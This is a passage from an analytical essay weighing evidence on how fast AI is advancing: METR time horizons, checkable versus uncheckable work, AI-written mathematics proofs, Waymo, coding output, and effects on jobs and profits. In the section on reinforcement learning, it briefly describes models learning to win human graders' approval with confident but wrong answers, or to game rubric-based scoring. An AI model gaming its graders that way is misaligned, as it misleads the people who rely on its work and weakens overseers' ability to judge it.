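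Some of those short tasks may be impossible, which is one of the objections Naam answers. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to use data it can't open. If 15 percent of delegated tasks are impossible, the agent has to succeed at 94 percent of the possible ones to reach 80 percent overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that would shorten the 80 percent horizon by a factor of more than five, but the 50 percent horizon by a factor of only about one and a half. If 20 percent were impossible, the agent would have to succeed at every possible task to reach 80 percent overall. A few impossible requests could therefore explain much of the gap at 80 percent, but the 15 percent figure is a guess.

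Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they probably keep the ones they think an agent would ruin. The delegated work is then easier than their work as a whole, which would make Naam's gap too small. As agents improve, researchers hand over harder tasks of the same length, so the success rate rises more slowly than the agents' ability, which would make recent progress look slower than it was. Nobody can correct for either effect without knowing which tasks people didn't delegate.

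Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's assessment gives some reason to believe Anthropic's models are improving quickly, and Naam complains that the company hasn't published comparable records. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lead would produce only about a threefold difference in horizon. To explain a factor of 33, Anthropic would have to be a year and a half ahead. A lead by Anthropic also can't explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much worse on delegated work than their benchmark scores imply.

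OpenAI's two figures for tasks of two to four hours point to faster progress than Naam's argument implies. If the second figure is for October, success rose from 23 to 46 percent in about seven months. Depending on the slope of the curve, this corresponds to between 1.9 and 2.6 doublings of the 50 percent horizon, or one every three to four months, which is close to METR's estimate. This is weak evidence that progress on real work isn't much slower than progress on benchmarks, because it rests on two data points and a changing mix of tasks.

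Naam could still be right about 80 percent success. Agents might be learning to finish more long tasks while still failing some short ones. This would be an important limit for business software. A company can't let an agent run its payroll while the agent still gets one in five ten-minute jobs wrong, even if it has become better at three-hour jobs.

### Errors in the human times

METR's horizons also depend on how quickly people did the tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the data on these times are too poor to support any conclusion. METR recruited engineers mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour. It offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task earned the largest one, so slower work could pay better. Many engineers had no background in the task they were given. A small review of recordings found that, on tasks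 of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit.

When METR tested problems from its own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired to set the baseline times. A task that takes a newcomer 27 hours may therefore take a maintainer only a morning. If OpenAI counts human hours as the time a researcher who knows the code would need, this difference alone could account for the factor of 13 between the two 50 percent horizons.

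Defenders of METR's graph often reply that such errors change every horizon by about the same factor and so don't affect the doubling time. One of Witkin's readers argues this, saying the straight line on a logarithmic scale is the interesting part. Witkin answers that the errors probably aren't uniform. An expert can't save much time on a one-minute task but may save a lot on a long one. Some tasks also have published solutions, which models may have memorised.

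A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes when it came out in March 2023. A rise from 4 minutes to 27 hours by November 2026 means the horizon doubled about every five months. Suppose experts would do the longest tasks ten times faster and the shortest no faster. The latest horizon then falls to 2.7 hours, and the doubling time rises to just over eight months. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 185 hours in January 2031, a little more than a work-month. The trend is still exponential even under this rather harsh assumption.

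*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of some of these errors using METR's data. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, whereas this analysis allowed for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

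ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to better engineers. If it did, ordinary engineers would need longer for those tasks than METR measured, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. This is the opposite of Witkin's worry. METR would have to release more data to settle the question.

A doubling time measured to within about 10 percent can still be a poor basis for a forecast four years ahead. If the true figure is between 3.2 and 4 months, the horizon in January 2031 could be anywhere from about 80 to 680 work-years.

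### Level, slope and meaning

Disputes about the level of the horizon are about what AI can do now. If the slope of the trend is right, an error in the level only delays the forecast. The table shows how long the trend would take to make up each ratio.

| Possible overestimate of the present horizon | Delay if it doubles every 3.6 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times (variation between people) | 4 months | 8 months |
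| 5 to 18 times (engineers new to the code) | 8 to 15 months | 16 to 29 months |
| 33 times (Naam, same models) | 18 months | 35 months |
| 133 times (Naam, projected frontier) | 25 months | 49 months |

If the slope stays steep, even Naam's largest ratio delays the forecast by only about two years. The more serious challenges concern the slope itself: Naam's claim that the gap is widening, the levelling-off curves, the choice between a 3.6-month and a 7-month doubling time, and Witkin's argument that errors grow with task length. The evidence up to November 2026 favours a doubling time of around four months on checkable software tasks. There is much less evidence that this pace will last another four years, because nobody knows what will replace the rapid growth of reinforcement learning.

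The remaining disputes are about what the measure means, so more precise timing wouldn't resolve them. Nguyen and Fithian ask whether an hour of human time represents the same amount of difficulty at every task length, and 80,000 Hours has to assume that long software tasks are a reasonable proxy for office jobs. Naam's comparison partly raises the same issue, since tidy tests and messy requests may measure different abilities.

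Even if the 80 percent horizon on delegated work is only 12 minutes now and doubles as slowly as every seven months, it will be about 28 hours in January 2031, or three and a half working days. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would be a year and a half of work. Either would be enough for people to routinely hand over tasks that take a skilled person a day, which is part of the test for a changed field. But the delegated tasks behind these figures come from AI companies, and neither projection shows that a lawyer or a teacher could hand over day-long tasks too.

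## Whether gains carry over to work that cannot be checked automatically

METR's longest time horizons come from tasks that a program can score. These results matter for law or teaching only if progress carries over to work that no program can score, such as negotiating a contract.

### Why reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and human readers score attempts far more slowly than automatic tests do. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) reports that rating a short criticism of a short philosophical argument took about 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, a million ratings would take 83 people a year and, at $60 an hour, cost $10 million.

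A large AI company could easily afford $10 million, so cost alone isn't the obstacle. Delay can be a bigger problem, because a law firm may not learn whether its strategy worked until the case ends three years later, after the developer has replaced the model several times. A model can also learn to get high marks from human graders by writing confident, well-organised answers that are wrong. Automatic tests have loopholes too, but developers can usually close them once they find them.

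Gains could still reach this kind of work through general skills and new ways of scoring, the two routes that 80,000 Hours relies on. A model that has learned from coding to notice when an earlier step was wrong might do the same when reviewing a contract. For scoring, a lawyer could list twenty points that a good contract review should catch, and an AI grader could count how many each attempt caught. But the model might learn to mention all twenty points without recognising which one matters to the client.

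General skills would improve AI in many fields at about the same time, including fields no developer had thought about. New ways of scoring its work would instead improve it one field at a time, probably starting where customers pay most.

### Where progress sped up

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a study of whether AI progress had accelerated. It used four measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
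|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | Yes |
| METR's 50 percent time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Several sets of mathematics problems | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools | No |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to early data, tested its predictions on later models, then added another data point and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months, so a curve couldn't do well just by matching old results closely.

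For the three measures that sped up, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate. It also couldn't isolate the cause, because developers made several changes in the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

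Epoch AI warned that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which AI companies have targeted and where computers can easily score answers. AI progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

The three measures also overlap. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, then choose the values that best match the known scores:

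score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. When Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models, the resulting capability estimates closely matched METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85. Acceleration in both measures is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two.

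Progress can also be uneven in ways that a single number doesn't show. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The index could rise quickly because of gains in coding while other abilities improved at the same pace as before.

Progress on WeirdML didn't speed up even though a computer can score its problems automatically, which is evidence against the idea that checkability explains everything. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such a restrictive setup. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace. If this explanation is right, an automatic score isn't enough, and developers also have to train for that kind of task. It would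 also be weak evidence against gains spreading through general skills, because heavy training on other code wasn't enough to speed up progress on WeirdML.

### METR's judgement tasks

In November METR also tested models on research tasks that require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But it also reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

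These two statements are hard to reconcile, though perhaps a design can be competent without being one METR would want to run. If the grades are right, models have improved noticeably in a year at work that only an expert can judge, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR probably used the data from Cooper and colleagues, since METR (2026) lists that dataset among the five tasks it tested Opus 5.5 on in September.

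Cooper and colleagues wanted a way to score reasoning about questions with no known answer, such as whether people have free will. Even on these questions, experts can often agree on whether a particular objection to an argument is good. Six people rated 951 objections for qualities such as correctness and strength, and gave each an overall score from 0 to 1.

One argument in the dataset tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A weak objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. A much better objection is that calling all her beliefs true already makes a moral claim. The experts scored the weak objection between 0 and 0.05 overall and the better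 one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the weak objection 0.9 for strength.

The main measure is how often a model puts two objections to the same argument in the wrong order, with bigger mistakes counting for more. In 2025, models with greater general capability did better, so that capability seems to have carried over to philosophy. Letting a model reason before it answered, the technique behind the fastest gains in code and mathematics, didn't typically help. These results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

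The dataset also shows how a new way of scoring can go wrong. One person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the objections, so a high score partly measures agreement with her. AI wrote a disproportionate share of the weak objections, while the long ones that Cooper and colleagues wrote were almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by recognising who wrote each objection, and training on such scores might make it better at judging writing style instead of philosophy.

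Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, which is a problem for both sides of the argument.

### Behind, or not improving?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving at it. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check. He thinks checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer. He accepts that judgement about research, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

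METR put the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, at about 40 minutes. If AI's progress on hard-to-check work lags by two years, it would reach the same horizon on that work in December 2026. It would then need about 3.6 more doublings to reach tasks that take a person an eight-hour day.

| Doubling time on hard-to-check work | Horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|
| 4 months | February 2028 |
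| 7 months | January 2029 |
| 12 months | July 2030 |
| 20 months | December 2032 |

A two-year lag alone would therefore lend little support to the narrow forecast. Progress would also have to be about five times slower than on checkable software tasks. The calculation overstates AI's usefulness in one respect, because a lawyer would hardly delegate briefs to a model that gets half of them wrong. Its starting point is also uncertain, because it is Todd's estimate converted into hours, and nobody has measured a general horizon for judgement.

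Todd adds that progress could be much faster if AI discovers a more efficient learning algorithm, and that the results of this search can probably be checked automatically. He thinks the discovery could come in as little as a year. AI has so far done poorly at inventing a training method, which gives some reason to doubt that it will happen that soon.

### Other subjects and paid office work

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that time horizons on software, science questions and mathematics contests ranged from about 50 to over 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving, which METR measured using data on Tesla cars, grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

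These results count against the idea that fast progress is limited to software. But some work outside software, such as answering multiple-choice chemistry questions, is as easy to check as a program. METR could only calculate horizons for benchmarks with clear scores, so the results don't show that fast progress extends to work that cannot be checked automatically.

Tests with human graders are more informative. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. The tasks, which experienced professionals supplied from their own work, took about seven hours on average. Other professionals compared the AI's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in about 48 percent of comparisons. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 did so in 83 percent.

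That is very fast improvement on tasks that typically take about a working day and that no program can fully check. But each task came with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas a lawyer often has to work out what a client should be asking for. A win rate is also a poor measure of how bad the failures are, which matters because an accountant who is usually better than a colleague but occasionally invents a figure would soon lose clients.

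*Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a harder test made up of 240 complete freelance projects, such as animations, architectural plans and computer games. The projects had taken people about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Common failures included corrupt files and missing parts. AI has improved a great deal since then, so this figure is a poor guide to how many such projects it could complete now.

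Both tests rely on human judgement, so checkability can't explain why AI scored about 48 percent on one and 2.5 percent on the other within about a month. The second test's longer projects, stricter standard and much greater amount of visual work probably explain most of the difference. Predictions about which jobs AI will do next should therefore consider these factors as well as whether a computer can check the result.

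### Mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of the idea that AI will be excellent at software and mediocre at everything else. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he found the proof with Claude.

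Neither result has much to do with business software. A forecaster who saw AI's success in coding and predicted only better coding would have missed two of the year's largest achievements.

But both proofs are as checkable as intellectual work can be, because they are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified the 17-million-line Riemann proof as correct the day after its release. Cooper and colleagues had used the truth of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a question that is not conceptual in their sense. The proofs are strong evidence that gains are not confined to software, but they are also what we should expect if gains are confined to checkable work.

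They also suggest that checkable work can require judgement that cannot itself be checked. A computer can check a finished proof, but not whether a half-formed strategy is promising. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof of the conjecture introduces a completely new construction. AI can apparently learn to make good strategic choices even when it gets a reliable score only at the end. Engineers and laboratory scientists also make many choices that nobody can score at the time but that eventually lead to a measurable result.

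It is unclear whether this judgement is useful for work that has no reliable score. People had stated both problems precisely long before AI solved them, but courts and hospitals seldom receive problems stated that precisely. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but people still have to decide whether a theorem is worth proving and whether the formal statement means what they intended. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so the Riemann proof is not evidence of AI working entirely alone.

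A computer also can't check whether people understand a mathematical proof. At a thousand lines an hour, a person would need more than eight working years to read a proof of 17 million lines. Within five days of the original, a 76,000-line version appeared, which would take about two weeks to read at the same speed. That is still very long, but AI's first answer may be a poor guide to how well people will eventually understand a result.

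### Driverless cars

Driving is the best-documented case of AI doing physical work at scale. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Fortune reported in November that, by Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Crashes are easy to count, but serious ones are so rare that checking how safely an AI drives takes a long time. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so even 270 million miles would lead to only about three deaths at the average human rate, too few for a firm comparison of fatal crashes. Simulations give results faster, but they cover only the situations their designers thought to include.

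On 11 November California barred Waymo from freeways. Several of its cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time in 2026, but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

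California stopped Waymo's freeway rides even though the company's injury record was very good. Regulators also expect a car to respect road closures and obey the police, which a crash rate doesn't measure. Developers in other fields could face the same difficulty. For example, a medical model might do very well on the outcome that is easiest to count and still behave in ways that no hospital would accept.

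Waymo shows that AI can do some physical work well, but transport has barely changed. Its total driverless mileage so far is less than 0.01% of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year. If its rides doubled every year until the end of 2032, they would reach about 32 million a week. That would transform the taxi business, but most transport workers have other jobs, such as driving lorries or buses or working in warehouses.

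### Where the line runs

The evidence suggests that AI progress depends more on whether work can be checked automatically than on whether it is software. AI has proved famous theorems, while OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the complex coding tasks for running trained models that Udinmwen describes. But checkability explains only part of the pattern. WeirdML is scored automatically and showed no acceleration, while GDPval scores rose quickly even though people graded the work.

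*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tested several explanations of why AI agents are much stronger at some tasks than others. It found little or no support for any of them, probably because of limits in the data and method. It concluded that simple, measurable properties of tasks don't easily describe where AI is strong.

It is more useful to ask how quickly developers can get a score they trust for a given kind of work, and how much they have trained models on it. Every field in the test includes some work that can be scored quickly and some that can't.

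| Field | What developers can score quickly | What is slow or hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Simulated strength, heat and flow | Whether a design suits the client and the site |
| Laboratory science | Predictions of known results | New experiments, and which question to ask |
| Medicine | Diagnoses that later records confirm | Treatments that take years to work |
| Law | Whether a cited case exists and supports the point | Strategy and negotiation |
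| Teaching | Answers to test questions | What pupils understand a year later |
| Media | Clicks, viewing time and sales | Accuracy and artistic quality |
| Transport | Simulated driving | Rare crashes and unusual roads |
| Construction | Whether plans follow building rules | Physical work on a changing site |

Supporters of the narrow forecast therefore have to argue more than that most professions lack automatic tests. They also have to argue that general skills won't carry over far enough and that developers won't find good substitutes for those tests in the next few years. GDPval makes that argument hard to believe for work that mainly produces documents, including a good deal of law and media. The argument is more plausible for teaching, where the results that matter appear late, and for construction, where robots can't practise on large numbers of real buildings.

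## What AI has changed in business software so far

AI has large effects on business software under both the narrow and the broad forecast, so its effects should show up there first. So far, AI has multiplied the amount of code developers produce but has raised the number of programs they release much less. Most companies still report no effect on their profits.

### How much code AI writes

Anthropic reported in its filing to go public that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer added over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. A quarter earlier, Anthropic had put that multiple at eight, according to The Decoder.

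The two figures in the filing are hard to reconcile if both refer to lines of code. If people wrote 10 percent of 45 times as much code, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024. Either Claude's share is closer to 98 percent, or Anthropic measures contributions by something other than lines of code.

Such shares also depend on what a company counts. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Months later, Anthropic put the share at just over 80 percent for code that went into its products, and over 90 percent when it also counted scripts and experiments. Shares this close to 100 percent have little room to rise, so they can't reveal much about future progress.

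Anthropic is an extreme case. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate that by the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30 percent of the functions that US contributors published in the programming language Python. Developers who adopted AI contributed only 3.6 percent more code. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) examined 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, and found signs of coding agents in 22 to 29 percent of them in 2025.

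Developers' use of AI has grown quickly since then. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) counted 16.5 million public commits (saved sets of changes) with a credit to an AI tool in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. Developers don't have to credit AI, so the count misses a lot of AI-written code, and part of the growth could come from developers crediting AI more often.

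### How much of it people keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. In the September 2026 version of the data, 59 percent of the lines the agents wrote ended up in a commit, up from 44 percent in the April version.

Some of the improvement may come from a different mix of projects and tools, since the number of projects more than tripled between the two versions. The data also cover only developers who chose to publish their sessions. They leave out sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent did, which makes agents look more efficient than they are.

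Developers may also keep code they haven't checked properly. In 41 percent of sessions, the agent wrote over 99 percent of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. Developers kept more of the agent's lines in these sessions, either because the code was better or because they looked less closely. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines of vibe-coded changes, nearly four times the rate for code people wrote themselves. With the April data, the ratio was nine to one, so agents may be getting safer, though the change in the sample affects this comparison too.

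Careless use of AI also takes up other people's time. Scientific American describes engineers who have to help colleagues finish vibe-coded programs, and open-source projects whose main developers lose time to poor AI-written submissions.

### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether more code leads to more finished software. It combines public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's private data on who used its AI tools.

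Developers who adopt AI differ from those who don't, and many people try a new tool just as they start a busy project. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to the tool work they would have done anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and had submitted work on the same date a year earlier. Choosing people from the previous year made undetected use of the same AI tools in the comparison group less likely, and avoided comparing keen adopters with people who had resisted AI. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had passed.

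The study then applied the same method to two products without AI: a paid GitHub subscription and Docker, a tool for packaging software. If the method were only detecting busy periods, these products would seem to raise output as much as AI did. Activity rose briefly after people adopted either product. After about five months, the subscription had no lasting effect, and Docker users made 23 percent more commits. For AI agents that work alongside a developer, the increase was 109 percent. Busy periods therefore probably account for no more than about a fifth of the effect, and perhaps less, since Docker itself may make people more productive.

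The method can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed for all developers between the two years. People who expected unusually heavy work might also have been more likely to try an agent than Docker. But among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, as we would expect if AI was the cause.

The table shows output after adoption as a multiple of what it would have been without adoption. A pull request is a proposed change that a developer submits for review, and a release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

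| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | All AI tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The two figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite from this study, eight times as much code and 30 percent more releases, come from different columns. The combined column adds up effects from different groups of developers, so it doesn't show the effect on any one group.

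The effect on releases is less certain than the effect on code. Claude Code users made 29 percent more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's tools were close to zero. The figure covers only developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted AI, so it misses anyone who released a program for the first time because AI made it possible.

### Why so little gets through

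Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A*, output at the next grows by a factor *G*. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, the relationship is:

1/*G*³ = 0.75/*A*³ + 0.25

Even if *A* is infinite, *G* can't exceed 1.59, because people still have to do their part of the next stage. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code to releases, gives a maximum increase in releases of about 9 percent, however much code AI writes.

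Agents have already passed that ceiling because they also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. The formula comes from one tool sold in 2022, so its exact numbers aren't very reliable. But it does show why writing code even faster would now achieve little compared with what help with reviewing and testing could achieve.

The software developer Willison (2026) writes that AI also helps him decide what to build and verify the result, the parts of the job that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be hard to automate. He still thinks his value depends on how deeply he understands the problem and the solution.

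### More programs, but not more use

A rise in releases matters little if few people use the new programs. Demirer and colleagues found that Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before agents became common and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser also rose sharply, and releases on Google's app store partly recovered from a long decline. But total use of each month's new releases over their first three months didn't increase in any of these stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people don't have time to discover them.

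Developers using AI agents can produce code much faster than usable software. In one project, developers and their agents wrote 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days for twelve programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop, Excel and Word. Malo and colleagues report that the typical program is rated only 50 percent ready for real work in the project's own plans.

None of this evidence covers business process software well. Companies usually keep such programs private or buy them from specialist suppliers, and the GitHub study excludes both kinds. An order-tracking program that a company built with agents for its own use wouldn't appear in an app store either.

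In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. They didn't say how much money was involved or how well the replacements worked.

National accounts up to 2025 show no shift from buying software to building it in-house. Purchased packaged software rose from 46.3 percent of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while software that companies built for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. But government statisticians value in-house software by what companies pay their developers, so the official figure wouldn't change if the same staff built twice as much with AI.

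Companies also have good reasons to keep buying software. Malo and colleagues point out that a company that builds its own program has to check it, connect it to other systems, maintain it and bear any losses if it fails. Suppose a payroll subscription costs $20,000 a year, and AI cuts the cost of writing a replacement from $200,000 to $10,000. If checking and maintaining the replacement takes a quarter of the time of an employee who costs $100,000 a year, that work costs $25,000 a year, so the subscription would still be cheaper. A tool that merges PDF files needs much less upkeep, so companies will probably replace such tools first.

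### Companies and routine office work

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is over 60 percent among computing and publishing companies. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. The Census figure is lower than Gallup's partly because it counts businesses instead of people, and most businesses are small.

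McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This is the strongest evidence that AI has so far done little for most companies. But a company counts the same whether AI raised its profits by 1 percent or 10 percent, so average gains could have grown while the share stayed flat. Competition may also pass the gains to customers. If every accounting firm halves its costs and its prices, clients benefit while the firms' profits stay much the same.

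The best evidence on routine office work comes from customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied about 5,000 support staff at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Staff with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and newer staff gained the most. The assistant predates ChatGPT, so the study shows that AI can help with routine work but not how much it helps now. Goldman Sachs now lists customer service among the occupations where AI is reducing employment.

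There is much less evidence about how AI has changed work on accounts, orders and payroll. Researchers can't follow this work from outside because companies don't publish records such as invoices, whereas programmers publish their code. In one test that Malo and colleagues cite, agents still had difficulty setting up and connecting business systems with many parts, which is much of what people who maintain business software do. The narrow forecast is therefore about work in which researchers have measured progress far less well than in programming.

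### Jobs

AI has probably slowed the growth of programming jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that, since ChatGPT appeared, employment of software engineers has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The estimate leaves out self-employed people, so part of the slowdown may come from engineers starting their own businesses.

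At three points a year, there would be about 11 percent fewer software engineers after four years than without AI, and about 26 percent fewer after ten. Companies can make these reductions just by hiring fewer people as others leave. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, claims that the company has instead hired more people because Claude makes staff more productive, though a company growing this quickly would probably have hired many people anyway.

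Layoffs are a poor measure of what AI has done. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune. US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, so even if all the AI layoffs were in the United States, they would be about 0.3 percent of the total.

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs and hiring freezes. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 percent of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when they explained such decisions, because it sounds better than financial trouble. In another, of over 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 percent had done so because of AI they were already using. Intuit, which makes accounting software, cut 3,000 jobs in May soon after it announced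 deals with AI companies, but its chief executive said AI was not the reason.

New York State asks companies to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one company had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers in the state's notices. This is weak evidence by itself, since a company might leave the box blank to avoid bad publicity. Counts of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high or too low. The Federal Reserve estimate is more useful because it doesn't depend on companies' stated reasons.

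### National output

AI has already raised US output, but mostly because companies are building data centres, so we can learn little from this about what AI does once it is running. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that construction and equipment for data centres have raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. Companies spend far more than this on data centres, but most of the money goes on imports, which don't count towards US output. The stock market boom has also made shareholders richer and led them to spend more, and the two effects together have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent.

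Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether its chips later automate a million jobs or sit idle. To judge AI's effect on business software, we need to know whether companies that use AI produce more with the same staff and equipment. Furman calls the signs of such productivity gains "debatable and not large". The building boom affects jobs too. Goldman Sachs estimates that employment in construction linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, more than all the layoffs that companies have blamed on AI.

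### Slow absorption or a delayed rise

People who expect slow change can fairly claim that AI's benefits shrink at each step from code to profits, even in software, its strongest field. If an eightfold rise in code produces 20 percent more software releases, a similar gain in drafting contracts or lesson plans might not change law or teaching much. But if the pattern continued, AI would change little even in business software, where the narrow forecast expects large effects.

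People who expect faster change can reply that most of these measurements describe the tools of 2025. The GitHub study follows people who adopted agents that year and ends in March 2026. Each new generation of tools has helped with later stages of the work, and developers now keep more of what agents write. AI companies' revenue has also grown quickly, so customers evidently expect some benefit. As with earlier technologies, companies may spend several years reorganising before the gains appear in their accounts.

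The evidence so far fits both accounts, but they predict different figures for the next two years or so. The cut-offs below are judgement calls.

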